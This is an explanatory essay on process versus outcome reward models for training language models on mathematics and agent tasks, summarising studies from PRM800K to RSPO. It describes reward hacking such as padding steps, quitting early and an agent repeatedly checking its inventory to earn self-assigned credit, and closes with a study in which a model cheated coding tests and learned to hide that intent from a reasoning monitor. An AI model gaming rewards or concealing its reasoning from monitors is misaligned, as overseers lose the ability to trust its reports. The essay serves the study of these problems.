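In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used human labels to train a grader. GPT-4 wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems from the MATH data set, with one step per line. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but didn't, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. They knew the right answer but saw no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. The data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the grader learned to predict the label after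 each step.

Most of these solutions were wrong because the researchers chose wrong solutions that the current grader rated highly. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2024) labels each step automatically. A model continues the solution from that step several times, and a program checks the final answers. If six of eight are right, the step can score 6/8, or 0.75.

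This score measures how promising a step is for one particular model, not whether the step is correct. A correct step scores low if the model can't finish from there, and a wrong step can score high if the model often corrects the mistake later. The scores are also noisy. With eight continuations, a step that leads to success half the time will score 0.25 or less about one time in seven. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that such labels are often worse than human ones, and that a filter combining both sources improves them. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds the two signals together, so its grader learns to predict both whether a step is correct and whether the solution will succeed.

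### Similar answers, fewer faulty steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer had at least one wrong step. For example, one solution contained the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12.

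The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a grader chose one. The table lists how the solution was chosen separately from how the model was trained.

| How the model was trained | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
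| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded for right answers got almost as many problems right as models trained to imitate human solutions, and they needed only a few tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But many more of their right answers rested on faulty steps. This supports the usual summary of the study, that supervising the steps improves the reasoning more than it improves the answers.

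The usual summary doesn't establish that step graders are better, because the "process" model in that comparison imitates complete human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues compared the two graders directly, the step grader was slightly better at choosing solutions and slightly worse as a source of reward. Neither difference means much, because people checked the reasoning in only 200 solutions per model, and for the model in the last row the rate of faulty reasoning was 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 7.1% if one was enough.

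The outcome grader did so well because it had partly learned to grade steps. Its scores agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. An assistant that manipulates its users, by contrast, may well raise their reported satisfaction.

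Declining to answer the 30% of problems on which the step grader was least confident also cut the system's error rate from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues used graders only to choose among solutions, not to train the generator, the model that wrote them. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. The step grader scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and the highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome grader did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

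The step grader also did better on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams that the models couldn't have seen before. With 100 solutions per question, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so some of the gap could have come from the data. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large step grader to label solutions for training smaller graders. The small graders were trained on the same solutions, and only the kind of label varied. Those trained on step labels still did better at every data set size.

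"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the difference from the 2022 result to the number of labels. Uesato and colleagues labelled 1,560 solutions, against 75,000 in PRM800K. In the later paper's data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better than outcome labels as their number grew. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another solution wrong adds little information compared with marking where it goes wrong.

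The grader still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball into hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? One solution ran as follows:

1. Alice can choose any of 5 balls and Bob any of 6, which makes 30 possibilities.
2. The bags match only if both move the same colour.
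3. There are five colours, so this can happen in five ways.
4. The probability is 5/30, or 1/6.

The grader accepted the third step, which is wrong. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she chose, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. When the generator is fixed, accepting such a mistake doesn't make it more frequent. A model trained on these scores would be rewarded for the mistake and would make it more often.

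### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step graders

Some early experiments found that step scores also helped in training. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues used them to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless left process reward models out of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It trained a precursor, R1-Zero, with rewards only for right answers and the required format. This training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

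DeepSeek's researchers tried step graders and list them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and people couldn't label enough steps. They also considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned grader supplied the reward. Retraining the grader to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They still thought such graders useful for ranking finished solutions, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' result.

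DeepSeek's researchers published no measurements of these failures and said the failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work. Their starting model already solved about one AIME problem in six, which was often enough for it to learn from right answers alone, so their results don't show what would happen on tasks a model almost never completes. However, later researchers largely share DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit regular errors in the grader without reasoning any better.

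### What happens when the scores add up

Even a grader that scores every step correctly can reinforce the wrong behaviour, because reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an attempt. Suppose a better grader scores each step from −1 to 1 and catches the mistake about the coloured balls. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
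| Wrong solution | 0.8, 0.6, −0.6, 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong solution with step 1 restated four times | 0.8 five times, then 0.6, −0.6, 0.4 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Stops after step 2 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

When step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution earns more than the correct one. A model that can't yet get step 3 right also earns more by stopping before it, just as the robot arm earned more by holding its brick than by risking dropping it. Lightman and colleagues saw something like padding before any training. In the first phase of their labelling, people built solutions one step at a time from the model's suggestions, and these solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. Their final grader counted neutral steps as good.

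Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for much of the reward hacking that others had attributed to step graders in general. Their method, PURE, trains the model to maximise the expected score of the weakest step:

maximise E[min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)]

where rᵢ is the grader's score for step i. Padding now earns nothing, because another good step can't raise the minimum. In the table, the correct solution beats both versions of the wrong one.

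The rule of scoring a solution by its weakest step comes from choosing among finished solutions, where it makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% by multiplying the step scores and 77.6% by taking the lowest. The choice mattered much more in training, which collapsed almost from the start when the reward was the sum of the step scores. With the lowest score as the reward instead, models trained on step scores alone reasoned about as well as models trained on checked answers, and needed only about 30% as many training steps.

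The weakest-step rule doesn't stop a model from quitting early. In the table, an attempt that ends after step 2 ties with the correct solution, and one that ends after step 1 would beat it with a score of 0.8. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of hacking, including responses that contained only one step and responses that planned a solution without carrying it out. Combining step rewards with rewards for checked answers on about a tenth of the data reduced the problem and produced their best model, which scored 82.5% on one set of competition problems and averaged 53.3% over five sets.

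### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, change what the step score measures. They reward a step for how much it changes the probability of reaching the right answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving the problem with the coloured balls, and its chances develop like this over the wrong solution:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
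|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reward for the step | | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

The rewards show which step was the mistake, and they add up to −0.40. Restating step 1 earns nothing, because it doesn't change the chance of success. Stopping after step 2 earns −0.70, because it cuts that chance from 0.70 to 0, and the total is again −0.40. Every failed attempt at this problem totals −0.40 and every successful one totals 0.60, however long it is.

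These totals come out the same because the reward is a difference in potential. Let V(s) be the probability of success from the text s, and let r be the true reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, a step from s to s′ earns

r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V is zero once the solution has ended. This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping. Shen and colleagues derive the same expression for the advantage of a single action, which is how much better it is than the model's usual action in that state. In general the two are equal only on average, because the next state may depend on chance. In text, however, the next state is always the old text plus the new words, as Yang and colleagues point out, so they are equal at every step if V is exact.

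A grader trained on sampled continuations estimates V. If a designer rewarded each step with V instead of the change in V, every restatement of step 1 would earn another 0.50. This would confuse reward with value, an error that Marklund and colleagues describe.

The fixed totals also mean that progress rewards can help only if the training method credits steps separately. GRPO uses only the difference between each attempt's reward and its group's average, so if it receives one total per attempt, totals of 0.60 and −0.40 have the same effect as 1 and 0.

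Setlur and colleagues add each step's progress to the usual learning signal for that step. They measure progress by how much the step changes a second model's chance of solving the problem. They call this second model the prover. If the learner served as its own prover, the extra term would repeat what the learning signal already contains. A prover that always succeeds or always fails, whatever the position, is no use either, because no step changes its chance of success. They prove that a suitable prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train, and they also found this in experiments.

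Compared with outcome graders, the progress graders made search among solutions over 8% more accurate. In reinforcement learning, they raised accuracy by over 6% and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These are among the better results for step rewards in training. But the theorem about potentials doesn't fully cover this method, because the method credits a step with its own progress and leaves out the later terms that would cancel that credit. A step that helps the prover but not the learner could still receive too much credit.

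### Step rewards without step labels

PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues presented in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), gets its step rewards from outcome labels. Its grader is a language model that starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the reward is

β log[grader's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token]

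where β is a constant. If the grader gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the reward is about 0.69β. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is −0.69β. The researchers add up these rewards over a solution and train the grader so that the total predicts whether the final answer is right. Tokens that are more typical of successful solutions end up with higher rewards, although nobody has labelled any of them.

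Because outcome labels are easy to get, PRIME keeps retraining the grader on the model's latest attempts. This partly answers DeepSeek's complaint about the resources needed to keep a grader up to date, and it gives the model less time to exploit any particular error. Cui and colleagues report that training was 2.5 times as fast as with outcome rewards alone and that the final reward was 6.9% higher. The grader still only estimates how much credit each token deserves, and those estimates can be wrong even when the total is correct.

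### Are outcome labels harder to learn from in principle?

If step rewards can come from outcome labels, they may already contain most of the information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a version of this. Under standard assumptions, the data needed to learn from outcomes exceeds the data needed to learn from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

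Jia and colleagues show that data covering the individual situations and choices are enough both for a learner who sees step rewards and for one who sees only final results. Neither learner needs data with complete sequences of good choices. Such sequences are very rare when the data come from random choices, like random guesses at the 20-switch lock, even though a good choice at any one step is common.

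The theorem depends on the data covering those situations. This is plausible for an agent on a grid, where many routes pass through the same square. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same state again. Unless the learner can treat different texts as alike, data that cover the last step of a good solution must already contain most of that solution. The theorem is therefore little help for problems a model almost never solves, where partial credit matters most.

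A polynomial factor can also be large in practice. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 10,000 for a 100-step solution. The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs, but an algorithm such as GRPO may use outcome labels far less efficiently than the best possible algorithm. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step supervision in experiments probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Step supervision would still be worth using while those limits remain.

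They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a valid process reward when a checker for final answers is available. This works because, as in the calculation with the coloured balls, the step rewards for an attempt add up to its true reward minus a constant, whichever model supplies the probabilities.

### Agents that act over many turns

A false line of algebra can be marked wrong regardless of what comes after it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that when a model acts over many turns, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. For example, opening a cupboard that turns out to be empty may have been a sensible thing to try. A grader therefore has to estimate an action's worth from how attempts end.

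In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents grade their own actions. In one task, a model with 8 billion parameters had to find its way around a house described in text and cook a meal. The game directly rewarded only a few actions, such as chopping the tomato, so after each attempt the model read the whole record and marked every action as useful or not.

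The model overrated the "inventory" command, which lists what the agent is carrying, and marked it useful in 81% of cases. Inventory checks made up 8.5% of the agent's actions before training and 24.3% after it had trained on its own marks. The agent had learned to repeat a harmless action that usually earned credit, much like the bicycle riding in circles.

To correct the bias, the researchers added a reward for keeping the marks in line with the results. If p is the share of the possible score that the agent achieved and q is the share of its actions that it marked useful, the extra reward is

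2 × clip(1.2 − 2|p − q|, 0, 1) − 1

where "clip" raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. An agent that achieves 20% of the score and calls 60% of its actions useful gets −0.2. If it calls only 25% of them useful, it gets the maximum of 1.

With this correction, inventory checks fell to 14.3% of actions. On validation tasks, the success rate was 27.9% with the game's rewards alone, 28.5% with the uncorrected marks and 34.7% with the corrected ones. So the biased marks did not make the agent worse overall, but they gave little of the benefit that the corrected marks did. The correction limits how many actions the agent labels useful, but not which ones, and this may be why the agent still checked its inventory more often than before training.

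Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between step rewards and results more directly in *RSPO*. They trained a step grader so that its scores over an attempt added up to the final reward, then used those scores alone to train a small model to find and buy products on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The model's success rate rose at first and then fell, while the reward from the grader kept rising.

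Their remedy, reward-swap policy optimization, uses step rewards to find new behaviour and final rewards to judge it:

1. A copy of the agent trains on the step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts the tasks, and the program stores its attempts.
3. The program replaces the step rewards in these attempts with the final rewards.
4. The original agent trains on final rewards for three updates. An eighth of its data comes from the stored attempts, with the most successful first, and the rest from its own.
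5. The cycle starts again from the improved agent.

If the copy learns useless habits from the step rewards, its attempts earn low final rewards and have little influence on the original agent. With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop and from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Gains were generally smaller with a larger model, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its ability to find varied solutions without help.

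Updating the copy adds training that the ordinary method doesn't have, so some of the gain might come from that. As a control, the researchers trained the copy on final rewards too, and success on WebShop was only 64.1%, which suggests that the step rewards themselves helped. However, each figure is an average of three runs whose results typically varied by four to six percentage points, about as much as the gain.

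*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing learned graders with a program that checks each step against rules derived from the step's declared input and output types. This removes the risk that a model will exploit a learned grader's errors, but a step with the right form may still be the wrong step to take.

### Does grading the reasoning make it less revealing?

Lightman and colleagues expected step grading to make models safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, which encourages reasoning people can follow. Uesato and colleagues gave another reason, which is that a model gains nothing from influencing later ratings if people rate each action by itself. A model rewarded for long-run satisfaction might instead learn to change what its users want.

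The main objection to grading steps is that written reasoning is useful for monitoring a model only if training hasn't taught the model to make it look good. Uesato and colleagues had cautioned earlier that the written steps may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, since most of the computation happens inside the network. If a grader rewards steps that look sound, a model can earn the reward by reasoning better or by writing a more convincing account of an answer it found another way.

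OpenAI researchers tested a related danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat the tests. The model often mentioned the cheating in its reasoning, so a second model that read this reasoning caught the cheating far more often than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model eventually learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

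The experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a reader of its reasoning without changing what it does. It doesn't show that ordinary step grading conceals anything, because that penalty targeted suspicious thoughts, while a process reward model usually marks mathematical mistakes. The risk is greater for current reasoning models than it was in 2023. Lightman and colleagues graded the steps of the solution itself, while newer models usually reason at length before writing a separate answer. A designer can grade the steps of a proof in that answer and leave the earlier reasoning ungraded.

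Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct reward for reasoning they would rate highly. Some indirect pressure on the reasoning remains, because rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.
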